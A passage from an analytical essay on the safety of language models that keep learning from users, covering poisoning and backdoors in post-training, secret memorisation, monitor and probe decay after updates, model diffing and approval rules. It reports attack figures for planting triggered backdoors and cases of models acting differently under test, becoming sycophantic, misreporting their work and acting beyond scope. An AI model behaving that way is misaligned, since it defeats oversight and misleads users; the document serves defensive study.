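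Results for a single stage of training can also overstate the risk. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in the example answers used to train models, then trained the models on people's preferences between answers. Corrupting 90 of the 4,500 examples that teach refusal (2%) made the models obey over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training afterwards reduced this to almost zero.

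The later stage seemed to remove the backdoor, but it came back when the researchers also corrupted 5% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. Corrupting that 5% alone had little effect. With the method that learns directly from pairs of answers, the smallest model obeyed almost every triggered request after about 22 corrupted refusals and 1% corrupted comparisons. Without the corrupted refusals, it took 2% corrupted comparisons to get the same result.

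Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates a backdoor but does not remove it. If a model receives a thousand small updates a year, there are many chances for a later contribution to reactivate a backdoor planted by an earlier one. Both contributions could pass testing if the developer tests each batch only by itself.

### One customer's secrets in another's answers

A model can reveal private data without any attack on its training. Suppose the programmer's session contains an access key of 20 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.1, its chance of writing the whole key in one attempt is 0.1²⁰, practically zero. If training on the session raises each probability to 0.9, the chance rises to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Researchers call this effect of training *memorisation*. Repetition makes it more likely, and a key that appears in every session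 of a large project could enter every batch.

A model can memorise less when trained on rewards than when trained on the text itself, but it can still memorise private data. A favourable rating makes every token in the answer more probable, including the name of a private function the model used correctly.

Frequent releases also make changes easier to trace. A competitor could ask the model the same questions before and after an update and compare the answers. The differences would reflect millions of sessions after a quarterly release, but perhaps 100,000 after a five-hour round, so a competitor who knew what a company had been working on that day would have a better chance of recognising its data.

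The developer must therefore either keep sensitive sessions out of the shared model, in which case the model learns nothing from them, or pay for separate weights. Current terms for business customers roughly do the former. The cheapest form of separate weights is an adapter for each customer, which keeps what is learned from one company away from its competitors but not from other people within the company. An adapter that learns from the payroll department's sessions could reveal salaries to anyone who uses it. If the lessons are stored as notes instead, the system can check a person's permissions before retrieving any of them, but there is no equivalent check for lessons stored in weights.

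*Differential privacy* is a compromise that lets a shared model learn from sensitive data. The developer limits each person's influence on the update and adds random noise, so that

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ are datasets that differ only in one person's data, M is the training procedure, S is any set of possible results, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. When ε is 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10%, plus δ.

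Frequent updates weaken this protection. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up. Someone who contributed to all 1,460 rounds in a year, each with an ε of 0.01, would reach a total of 14.6. Since e^14.6 is more than two million, the guarantee would be almost worthless. More careful accounting gives lower totals, but a more serious problem remains. The method hides whatever only one person supplied, including lessons the model is meant to learn, such as the new name in the programmer's private library.

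### More routes to the weights

Developers also have to protect the systems that carry out the updates. With quarterly releases, staff can open a path from the training cluster to the public servers a few times a year, watch the transfer and close it. A five-hour update cycle needs the path open all the time, to bring users' sessions in and send new weights out. An intruder could steal or change what is stored on any machine along the path, including the data store, the evaluation system and the checkpoint store.

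RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identified 38 ways to attack the systems that hold a model's weights. It recommends, among other things, keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and giving few people access. A developer that uses fast updates can still follow this advice, but it has to automate steps that staff could otherwise supervise, and each automated account with access to the weights becomes a target.

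Sending only the differences between versions, as Cursor does, also creates a security risk. An intruder who already had a full copy of the model could keep it up to date by stealing files of about 50 gigabytes. A transfer of that size would stand out on a network that normally sends only text to users, but less so on one that sends out new weights all day.

The developer can sign a checkpoint to stop intruders from replacing it. A program calculates a *hash*, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Each server recalculates the hash and loads the weights only if the signature matches. The Open Source Security Foundation published version 1.0 of a standard method for signing models in 2025. At 10 gigabytes a second, hashing a terabyte takes 100 seconds, and several machines can share the work.

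A signature proves where a file came from, but not that the data behind it was clean. If an intruder changes the reward formula or the training examples, the system will sign the corrupted result like any other. It helps to keep the signing key away from the training cluster and have the evaluation system sign only checkpoints that pass its tests.

### When one version trains the next

Shared learning also trains later versions of a model on its own answers, because on-policy data contains them. A slight tendency can therefore grow over many rounds. For example, if one answer in 1,000 recommends an unsafe setting and each round raises the odds of this by 1%, no single test would detect the change. After 700 rounds, or about six months at four rounds a day, the odds would be over 1,000 times higher, and more than half the answers would recommend the setting. A developer that compares each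 checkpoint only with the previous one could miss this, so it also has to compare new checkpoints with much older ones.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises the broader concern that goals and values could spread between copies of a model through shared memory or shared weight updates. According to the essay, this has already happened indirectly, when chatbots with a certain persona persuaded users to post text that evokes the same persona in other chats. With shared learning, values could spread without people passing the text along. The essay describes this as more dangerous in weights than in readable text, although an agent could copy text files more easily. The essay includes no experiments, and how far values would spread in a real product is unknown.

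Experiments indicate that traits can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them, an effect called *subliminal learning*. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a "teacher" model told to love a certain animal continued lists of random numbers. The researchers removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 examples. The student sometimes acquired the same preference. When the animal was the wolf and the student was trained with a LoRA adapter of rank 32, the share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

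The effect was weak with very small and very large adapters and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on context, and the rate for wolves fell to 12.9% when they removed the standing instructions the student had seen during training. Nief and colleagues call the effect an unstable channel for passing on behaviour.

This is reassuring for systems like Cursor's, which change all the weights, but less so for personal adapters. The effect was also strongest when the standing instructions were the same in training and in use, as they tend to be in a product. Still, the teacher in these experiments had an exaggerated obsession and produced all the data, whereas a live model learns from sessions that mix its own words with those of many different people.

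### Defences and the time they take

Most defences need time, either to gather evidence about users or to watch what a new version of the model does. The delays below are rough estimates based on how each method works.

| Defence | What it makes harder | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Account reputation | Attacks from many new accounts | Days or weeks for new users' feedback |
| Limits per user | One account dominating a batch | None directly, but rare lessons take more rounds |
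| Anomaly checks | Coordinated or unusual feedback | Minutes if automatic, hours or days with human review |
| Held-back batches | Attacks that come to light while the data waits | The whole waiting period |
| Signed checkpoints | Replacing weights after testing | Seconds or minutes |
| Staged rollout | A visible fault reaching all users | Hours or days |

Giving more weight to users with established reputations builds on the finding of Ju and colleagues that a user's other messages help to identify a troll. But an attacker can behave well for a month or take over an old account, and the model will learn less from newcomers, who may have different needs.

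Limits per user mainly delay an attack. If an attack needs m hostile sessions and the attacker controls K accounts that can each contribute c sessions per round, the attack takes m/(cK) rounds. If it needs 250 sessions and the attacker has ten accounts limited to one session each per round, it takes 25 rounds, or a little over six days at four rounds a day. If each account could contribute ten sessions per round, the attacker would finish in the third round, on the first day. The delay helps only if the developer is looking for coordinated accounts and can undo what they have already contributed.

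Anomaly checks work best on large collections, where a program can detect that 50 accounts praised the same odd piece of code. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that harmful examples are much harder to detect when they arrive one by one, as they do in per-interaction learning, than when a filter can examine a whole dataset. A personal adapter limits the damage to one customer, but that customer's own sessions may include hostile text, such as text from a web page an agent has read.

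Holding data back conflicts most directly with batched online learning. If Cursor waited three days before using each batch, the model would be about 12 versions newer than the one that produced the data and would learn less reliably from it. A developer could use feedback from trusted accounts immediately and hold back the rest, though this would make trusted accounts more valuable to attackers. It could also train on fresh data from a small group of users and delay the release to everyone else, which would protect most users while keeping the data on-policy.

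In a staged rollout, a small share of users gets the new version first. Microsoft concluded after Tay that a company cannot fully predict misuse before people use a system, which is a good reason to start small. Rarer faults take longer to find. If a fault appears in a share q of sessions, the developer needs about 3/q sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a fault in one session out of 10,000, that is about 30,000 sessions, or three hours if the first group has 10,000 sessions an hour. A person or program must also recognise the fault. A backdoor that responds only to the attacker's phrase would probably never appear.

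### How long should a developer wait?

A developer could test whether delaying updates makes attacks easier to stop by having its own team attack an isolated copy of its system. The team would get a fixed number of accounts and hostile sessions, and the copy would use the same mix of rewards, filters and tests as the real product. Some runs would train on feedback immediately, and others after a day, a week or a month. In each run, the researchers would record whether the planted behaviour reached simulated customers before the defenders found and removed its source.

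Researchers would need to run hundreds of rounds with models of several sizes and vary the number of hostile sessions separately from the batch size. This would show whether poisoning through live feedback takes a constant number of hostile examples, as it does in pretraining, and whether slow attacks survive the clean training between hostile contributions. To measure leakage, volunteers could include invented secrets in their sessions, and other testers could try to recover them after each update.

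If waiting a day stopped most attacks and waiting a month stopped few more, updating daily would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the model still learned well from day-old data. If many attacks stayed hidden for the whole month, longer waits would not solve the problem, and the developer would have to restrict what feedback can change, for example by letting votes affect style but requiring independent evidence for facts and secure code.

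## Can a model that keeps changing be tested, approved and studied?

Suppose a government institute takes three weeks to test a coding assistant for dangerous abilities. If the developer completes four five-hour rounds a day, users will have received 84 newer versions by the time the institute reports.

With a fixed model, the institute tests the same weights that people use, so its findings about them hold until the next release. For a model that learns from its users, "the evaluation has a half-life", according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In its essay's example, the test results for CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant, could expire without any attack. Before deployment, CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities. Over the next six months, it learns how to exploit those vulnerabilities from security researchers who have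 good reasons to discuss them. It also learns that people who push back against a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, so it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise formal tests and behave more cautiously in them than in ordinary use.

Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, considers current evaluations too expensive to run continually, which makes it hard to repeat them after every update. Chan adds that a model could overfit to tests it is given repeatedly, especially if it learns from them. A developer can keep its own test conversations out of the training data, but can't easily exclude those of outside testers who use ordinary accounts.

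*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* extends the argument from abilities to values. Before release, a company can choose training tasks that reward good conduct, but after release, the model's job largely determines what training rewards. The essay compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time, or who work in sales and become better at manipulating others. It notes that one of the simulated users in OpenClaw-RL already rewarded the model for homework answers that lacked the usual signs of AI writing.

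The essay also predicts that models will reflect on their goals, for example when two instructions conflict, and will sometimes replace several values with one simpler principle. Its example is a person who starts from common-sense morality and ends up caring only about maximising welfare. A model that learns from use could carry such conclusions into all its later work. The essay contains no experiment to test this and notes that other researchers disagree about how likely such reflection is.

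Fixed weights do not guarantee good tests, however. GPT-4o was fixed when OpenAI tested it, and the required tests still missed its sycophancy. External memory also makes a fixed model harder to test. Testers can invent a large store of notes, but according to the essay, they probably cannot imitate the long chains of connected events behind real notes. The argument for fixed models is therefore strongest for faults in the weights, such as a model no longer refusing requests it should refuse.

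### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model keeps its safety training when it learns something unrelated. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 maths problems. Another model judged the Llama model's answers to three collections of harmful requests.

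| Method in the second stage | Unsafe answers | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| Penalty for changing weights important to safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| Merging the weight changes from both stages | 16.0% | 22.8% |
| Replay of safety examples | 0.5% | 22.0% |

The replay method in the last row, Dark Experience Replay, keeps a small set of harmful requests together with the scores z that the safety-trained model gave to each possible token. The new training then minimises

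L = L_maths + λ · E‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) is the current model's scores for a harmful request x and λ sets the importance of preserving the old behaviour. Alssum and colleagues used 250 safety examples, or 5% of the number of maths problems. The method also worked when they made a tenth of the fine-tuning data harmful, with 2.3% unsafe answers against 76.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Cutting the safety examples to 50 raised the figure only to 3.5%.

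The remedy made the model overcautious. In the test with harmful data, it refused 14.4% of requests that only sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. A gate therefore has to measure needless refusals as well as unsafe answers. The damage depended on the subject. When the second stage taught the model to classify film reviews, only 6.2% of its answers were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning.

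Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, blame much of the damage on poorly chosen training settings. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on a general set of instructions and measured unsafe answers by searching for typical refusal phrases, a crude test. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and similar settings reduced the unsafe share from 16.0% to 4.6%. Their own method keeps a running average of the weights during training:

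θ_avg ← η · θ_avg + (1 − η) · θ

Here θ is the newest weights and η determines how much of the earlier average to keep. Averaging lowered the share to 2.7% without any safety examples. More averaging lowered it to zero but made the model clearly worse at following instructions. On a harder set of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around refusals, the averaged model gave unsafe answers 37% of the time, down from 58% after ordinary fine-tuning.

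Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the weights. As the noise increased, refusals disappeared while the quality of ordinary answers fell only slowly. A developer could therefore see good coding scores after an update that had removed most of the model's refusals.

These results give a concrete reason to worry that tests go out of date as a model changes, but they don't predict what would happen to Composer. Both teams trained small models once, by imitation. On-policy reinforcement learning, which Cursor uses, usually changes weights less. Kim and colleagues also found that larger batches and smaller steps helped preserve refusals. Cursor's live training needs large batches, but it also takes very large steps. Someone would have to measure refusals over hundreds of live rounds to learn whether the harm from large steps outweighs the benefits of large batches and reinforcement learning.

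### What a gate can detect in a few hours

A collapse like the one on maths problems is easy to detect. If a model that gave unsafe answers to 0.5% of harmful requests now gives them to 66%, a few dozen requests will reveal it. Smaller changes need far more. A common rule for comparing two versions is

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of conversations needed with each version, p is the average of the two rates of harm and d is the difference between them. With that many conversations, a real difference of size d has an 80% chance of showing up at the usual 5% significance level.

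| Rate of harm before → after | Conversations needed with each version |
|---|---|
| 5% → 10% | about 440 |
| 1% → 2% | about 2,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 → 2 in 1,000 | about 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 → 2 in 10,000 | about 240,000 |

For a product with ten million conversations a day, the last row is the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 harmful conversations a day.

Generating the test conversations takes little compute. A model the size of Kimi K2 would need about 21 GPU-hours to generate 240,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, at the speed assumed for training. Even if generation took ten times as long, about 110 GPUs could finish in two hours.

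Judging the conversations is harder. Suppose an automatic classifier finds every harmful conversation but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 2,400 harmless conversations along with the 48 harmful ones from the new version, and chance variation in the false alarms would hide the increase from 24 to 48. People would have to read every flagged conversation. At two minutes each, that would take 82 hours, so a two-hour gate would need 41 reviewers, four times a day.

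The developer could instead watch real traffic after release. If the first group of users has 10,000 sessions an hour, collecting 240,000 takes a day, by which time four newer versions will have replaced the one under test. The developer could pool data from several versions, but then it would not know which update caused the harm.

If a gate makes 100 independent comparisons at the 5% level, about five will raise a false alarm even when nothing has changed. A stricter level that keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5% requires about 2.4 times as many conversations.

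Testers can use the available hours better by choosing prompts that provoke the fault. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary conversations may occur once in 100 on prompts designed to cause it, and then 2,400 such prompts are enough. But testers have to suspect the fault before they can write these prompts, and they may not know how often the situations that cause it arise in real use.

Chan suggests another economical method, *metamorphic testing*, in which testers check that an irrelevant change to a question does not change the answer, rather than comparing answers with a key. In Chan's example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws have changed. The programmer's assistant should likewise use the same function name whether a request is polite or rude, and this test would still work after the library renamed the function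 again. Chan notes that researchers have not yet applied the method to continual learning and that it is probably not enough by itself.

A five-hour cycle like Composer's therefore leaves time to find broken refusals, large losses of skill and moderately common faults, but not a doubling in the rate of a rare harm that nobody has thought to test for.

### Monitors fitted to an older version

A developer could also look inside the model after each update. In a hypothetical example from an essay by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, researchers have identified 50 internal features responsible for refusals. They could check those features after every batch and perhaps find damage before it affected the model's answers. According to the essay, mature tools for this do not exist.

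The simplest existing tool is a *linear probe*. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A probe multiplies them by weights of its own and adds the results to get a score,

s = w · x + b

where x is the activations, w the probe's weights and b a constant. If s reaches a threshold T, the probe flags the prompt, for example as harmful. Probes are cheap enough to run on every conversation, but researchers fit w to the activations of one checkpoint, and training changes those activations.

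Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two small models and applied them unchanged to updated versions. Duan measured the probes' quality by *AUC*, the probability that a probe scores a random example of what it looks for higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. After fine-tuning with adapters, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the type of adapter. After *quantization*, which stores the same weights less precisely to save memory, it fell that much in less than 4% of cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss of 0.08 to 0.10 after researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights to refuse harmful requests.

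Other probes kept working after much heavier training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models. He applied them to each model's chat version and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from the same base with 800,000 training examples. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees in these later models, but the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.027 on the original prompts and 0.053 on a new set.

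The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Across all updates, Duan's probes for private information had large drops in 57% of cases, but those trained on the XSTest prompts had them in only 8%. Tsatsos also trained his probes on XSTest, and he chose the layer where the two kinds of prompt were easiest to separate, while Duan included six layers at fixed depths. How well a probe keeps working probably depends more on what it detects and which layer it reads than on the amount of training. Tsatsos also found that the size of the rotation did not predict the change in accuracy.

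A good AUC does not show that a monitor is still usable, because AUC does not depend on the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each threshold so that a probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to an updated model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, and fell by at least half in one. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

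In a simplified example, suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and T lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so 1% of them reach it. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, all prompts keep their order, so AUC stays the same. But T is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the average, and 15% of harmless prompts reach it. On a million harmless conversations a day, false alarms would rise from 10,000 to 150,000.

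The developer can correct the threshold quickly. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new T, which brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine cases in their first group. The method needs no new labels, so a program could run it in every five-hour round.

Restoring a probe's ability to tell prompts apart takes more work, but Duan found that the information usually remains in the activations and has only moved. A program that compared activations before and after the update, again without labels, repaired all 111 stale probes that needed it in one set of tests. But the standard was lenient. According to Shire and Kim, Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried this kind of realignment and found that it often left the false-alarm rate far from its target.

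Probes can therefore keep up with frequent updates if the developer recalibrates and checks them each time. They still detect only what researchers trained them to detect, sometimes inaccurately. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

### Comparing two checkpoints

Testers who don't know what an update has changed can search for differences with *model diffing*, which compares the internal activations of two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) stresses that, unlike ordinary tests, this method doesn't require researchers to know what to look for. In principle, it could point to a change like GPT-4o's flattery even if nobody had written a test for it.

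One approach uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often tell what a feature responds to, such as apologies or discussions of money. If the dictionary still fits after an update, they can see which features have become more or less active.

Existing dictionaries often fit a changed model. Tsatsos summarises a study of Mistral-7B in which a dictionary made for the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat version's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary made for the chat version itself. With an early Gemma model, however, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested the removal of half the weights in a newer Gemma model. With the better of two removal methods, the existing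 dictionary left 2.4% of the variation in activations unexplained, up from 1.1% before the removal.

A harmful habit that appears in one conversation out of 10,000 hardly affects these averages, so it could lie entirely within the small part that the dictionary misses. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps a dictionary fixed so that any change in its features must come from the model, but a fixed dictionary has no entry for a feature that training has newly created.

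If an update changes few features, people could inspect them all. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of features tied to particular abilities. A batch of sessions from thousands of programmers covers many more subjects, so it may well shift more features.

A *crosscoder* avoids the problem of missing entries by learning one dictionary for both checkpoints. It describes a pair of activations, a from the old model and b from the new one, with a single list of active features z and reconstructs each with its own matrix:

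â = W_old · z and b̂ = W_new · z

A feature with large entries in W_new and almost none in W_old has probably appeared during the update. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain why standard crosscoders miss small changes. They learn to reduce the total reconstruction error, and a rare, slight change contributes very little to it. The researchers therefore added a term for the difference between the two models:

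L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (W_new − W_old) · z‖²

They also reserved most of the dictionary for features that the two models do not share. They tested the method on ten models with up to 9 billion weights, each of which other researchers had trained to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief or a preference for cats. In each case the method found features that controlled the peculiarity, so that strengthening or weakening them changed the model's behaviour. Training the crosscoder took about 200 million tokens. Running that much text through two models the size of Kimi K2 would take roughly 18 GPU-hours, not counting the crosscoder's own training, so computing time alone would not rule out using the method for frequent updates.

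*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) presents a simpler method. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through both checkpoints and averaged the difference in activations on the first five tokens. They then scaled this average and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. A model trained on false facts about baking wrote about baking in response to unrelated requests. An AI agent given such results identified the general subject of a model's fine-tuning more than twice as often as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times as often.

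In the same study, the trace is strong because every training example has the same subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed it. Cursor's batches contain many kinds of work, and replaying old examples adds more variety. A few hundred hostile sessions in such a batch could therefore change the model while leaving a much weaker trace than the baking data did. Researchers need to test these tools on mixed updates before anyone relies on them as part of a gate.

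### Testing only the difference

Supporters of frequent updates can reply that testers don't have to start again with each version. If they have tested one checkpoint thoroughly and the next differs only slightly, they can concentrate on the difference. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes *drift bounds* along these lines. A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state, and exceeding that limit would automatically trigger a new evaluation.

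Such a limit has to be measured from the last fully tested checkpoint, because small updates can add up. If each update moves the weights by at most r, a thousand updates in unrelated directions typically move them by up to about 32r, but a thousand in the same direction can move them by up to 1,000r. Users who consistently reward the same thing, such as praise, push the model in one direction.

The developer also has to choose what to measure. Distance between the weights is easy to calculate, and Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further tended to give more unsafe answers. But a small change to the right weights can still matter a lot. Tsatsos found that rotation inside the model is a poor guide to whether probes still work. The most direct measure is how much the probabilities of the model's answers change.

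In theory, a limit on how much token probabilities can rise could guarantee safety without further tests. If no token's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1 + ε, a harmful answer of 1,000 tokens can become at most (1 + ε)¹⁰⁰⁰ times more probable. With ε at 0.1%, that is a factor of 2.7. For the factor to stay below 2, ε must be under about 0.07%.

But this limit would also prevent useful learning, such as raising the probability of `load_table` from 5% to 90%, an 18-fold increase. The developer therefore needs to allow large changes where the lesson applies and almost none elsewhere, as selective self-learning tries to do. The developer can check this on a sample of prompts but not on every prompt, so the arithmetic no longer guarantees anything.

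The Oxford Martin essay also suggests separating the parts of a model that learn from the parts that keep it safe, which has a similar weakness. Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned their model on maths using adapters, which leave the original weights untouched, but it still lost most of its refusals. This happened because an adapter can override behaviour that the original weights would have produced alone.

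Bounded updates could still be safer in practice, and experiments could show by how much. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that testing the same ability before learning, right after it and again after a controlled update gives better evidence than a single score at the end of a long history. A developer could run such tests on a thoroughly tested checkpoint as it goes through several hundred live updates under a drift limit. In some rounds, a separate team would secretly introduce changes of known size, such as weaker refusals in one subject or a false fact about one library. The quick test of the difference would decide whether each version could proceed. Outside experts would give a random sample of the approved versions the full examination without seeing the quick results.

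The most important figure is how often the full examination finds a serious fault that the quick test missed. If the experts examined 60 approved versions and found no such fault, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, by the same rule of three that applies to rare faults in a staged rollout. That would be too high for a product with 1,460 versions a year. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have to examine 300 versions without finding a serious fault. The examinations would be expensive, but if the quick test proved reliable, the developer would not have to repeat them for every update. But the results would apply only to updates of the same kind and size, so a new reward formula or a new base model would need new evidence.

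According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, AI companies may use models that change without limits only internally and with trusted partners, and give the public frequent snapshots that have each passed the full tests. The public would still use the same weights that the company tested, but the company could release snapshots only as often as it could test them. The least predictable models would also remain in use inside the company.

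### Approval rules for products that change

The Oxford Martin essay says that current governance frameworks assume a clear line between development and deployment. This is broadly true of pre-release tests, but some laws already provide for products that learn.

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A coding assistant is not high-risk merely because it uses a language model, but a hiring tool built on the same model could be. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they reach the market. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, as can happen when one version's answers help to train the next. They must also address any such feedback loops.

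Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure that checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A company could therefore update a hiring tool every night without a new assessment, as long as the updates stayed within what it had described.

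It is hard to describe the changes precisely enough. "The model will learn from recruiters' corrections" specifies the source of the data but almost nothing about the result. A useful description would state which behaviour may change, by how much, and which tests must still give the same result. For the hiring tool, it might allow new job titles but forbid changes that widen the gap between the scores of equally qualified men and women.

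The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical software, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. For example, a company whose software detects fractures in X-rays could plan to retrain it on images from additional scanners. It would commit to releasing a new version only if, on a fixed set of images, that version found at least as many fractures as the previous one and raised no more false alarms.

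This works well for a narrow task with known answers. Doctors can label the X-rays, and two or three numbers measure most of what matters. No comparable test set exists for a general assistant, which writes code, discusses illnesses and comments on business proposals. A plan might still suit an assistant that a company sells for one purpose, or one kind of update to a general model. For example, the plan could permit updates that teach the model the names of new library functions, provided that its test results on refusals, privacy and medical advice stay the same.

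The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Developers that sign it give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and update it if they have reason to believe that its justification for accepting those risks no longer holds. For their most capable models, they also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. At four rounds a day, about 730 versions of a model could appear in that time. A sudden jump in ability would clearly call for an earlier report update, but slow drift could go unreported until the next one was due.

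Rules that apply only to release would also not cover risks during training. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring *safety cases* before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under particular conditions. Unlike a list of test scores, it must include the reasons the tests are sufficient and the assumptions behind the conclusion.

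A developer with a release cycle of several months could write a safety case before each major stage of training. In batched online learning, training never really stops, and nobody could write and review a new case every five hours, so the case would have to cover the whole procedure. The developer might argue in it that any version is safe enough if its data passed certain filters, its behaviour stayed within a drift limit and it passed a specified gate. Reviewers would examine the evidence for each claim, including how often the gate had missed faults the developer planted. They would also have to agree in advance which results would stop the updates, so that the developer couldn't redefine its limits after a surprising result.

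## Is a fixed or a frequently updated model easier to repair?

Suppose a coding assistant starts switching off a security check whenever a download fails. The programmer gets the file and the code runs, but anyone who controls the network can now tamper with later downloads. Once the assistant's developer learns of the fault, it has to stop the assistant from writing such code, remove whatever in the training causes it, and confirm that the repair has broken nothing else. A method that speeds up one of these tasks can slow down another.

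A developer that tests a repair only for the original fault can miss new ones. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness" but had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI has not shown that the improvement caused the new faults, though Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope.

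### Stopping the fault without changing the weights

The quickest remedy is usually to add a line to the model's standing instructions, such as "never disable certificate checks". OpenAI used this method on the Sunday night of the GPT-4o rollout. Instructions can also supply facts that a fixed model lacks. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from Claude's instructions about the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026, after Claude's training data ended.

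If the fault is recent, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, which took OpenAI about 24 hours with GPT-4o. It can also withdraw the model altogether, which stops any fault but also stops all the model's useful work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received an export-control order on June 12 barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

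### A learned prefix

Models sometimes ignore written instructions. A learned prefix works like a written instruction but can have a much stronger effect on the model. A model converts each token of an instruction into a list of numbers before processing it. With a learned prefix, training sets those numbers directly, so they don't have to correspond to any words.

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) used prefixes of 50 such lists as safety patches. In Llama-2-7B, each list has 4,096 numbers, so a patch has about 205,000, equal to 0.003% of the model's weight count. The patch leaves the weights unchanged, and the developer can remove it at any time.

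The method needs a safer reference model, which can come from a different family because the developer uses only its answers. Training works as follows:

1. The developer starts with the numbers for a short instruction, such as "Generate safe responses".
2. Training adjusts the prefix until the patched model imitates the reference model's answers.
3. The developer pairs safe answers from the reference model with unsafe ones from the original, and discards pairs without a clear difference.
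4. Training adjusts the prefix again to favour the safe answer in each pair.

The last step minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log(p₊(y_s) / p₀(y_s)) − log(p₊(y_u) / p₀(y_u)) ] )

Here p₀ is the probability of an answer without the prefix, and p₊ is the probability with it. y_s is the safe answer and y_u is the unsafe one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the prefix makes the safe answer more probable relative to the unsafe one. Imitation alone left the text almost as toxic as before, while preference training alone made it much less fluent.

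Arif and colleagues tested patches against toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests. These are some of the results:

| Measure and model | Original | Written instruction | Learned prefix | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic answer in 25 tries, Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| The same, Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
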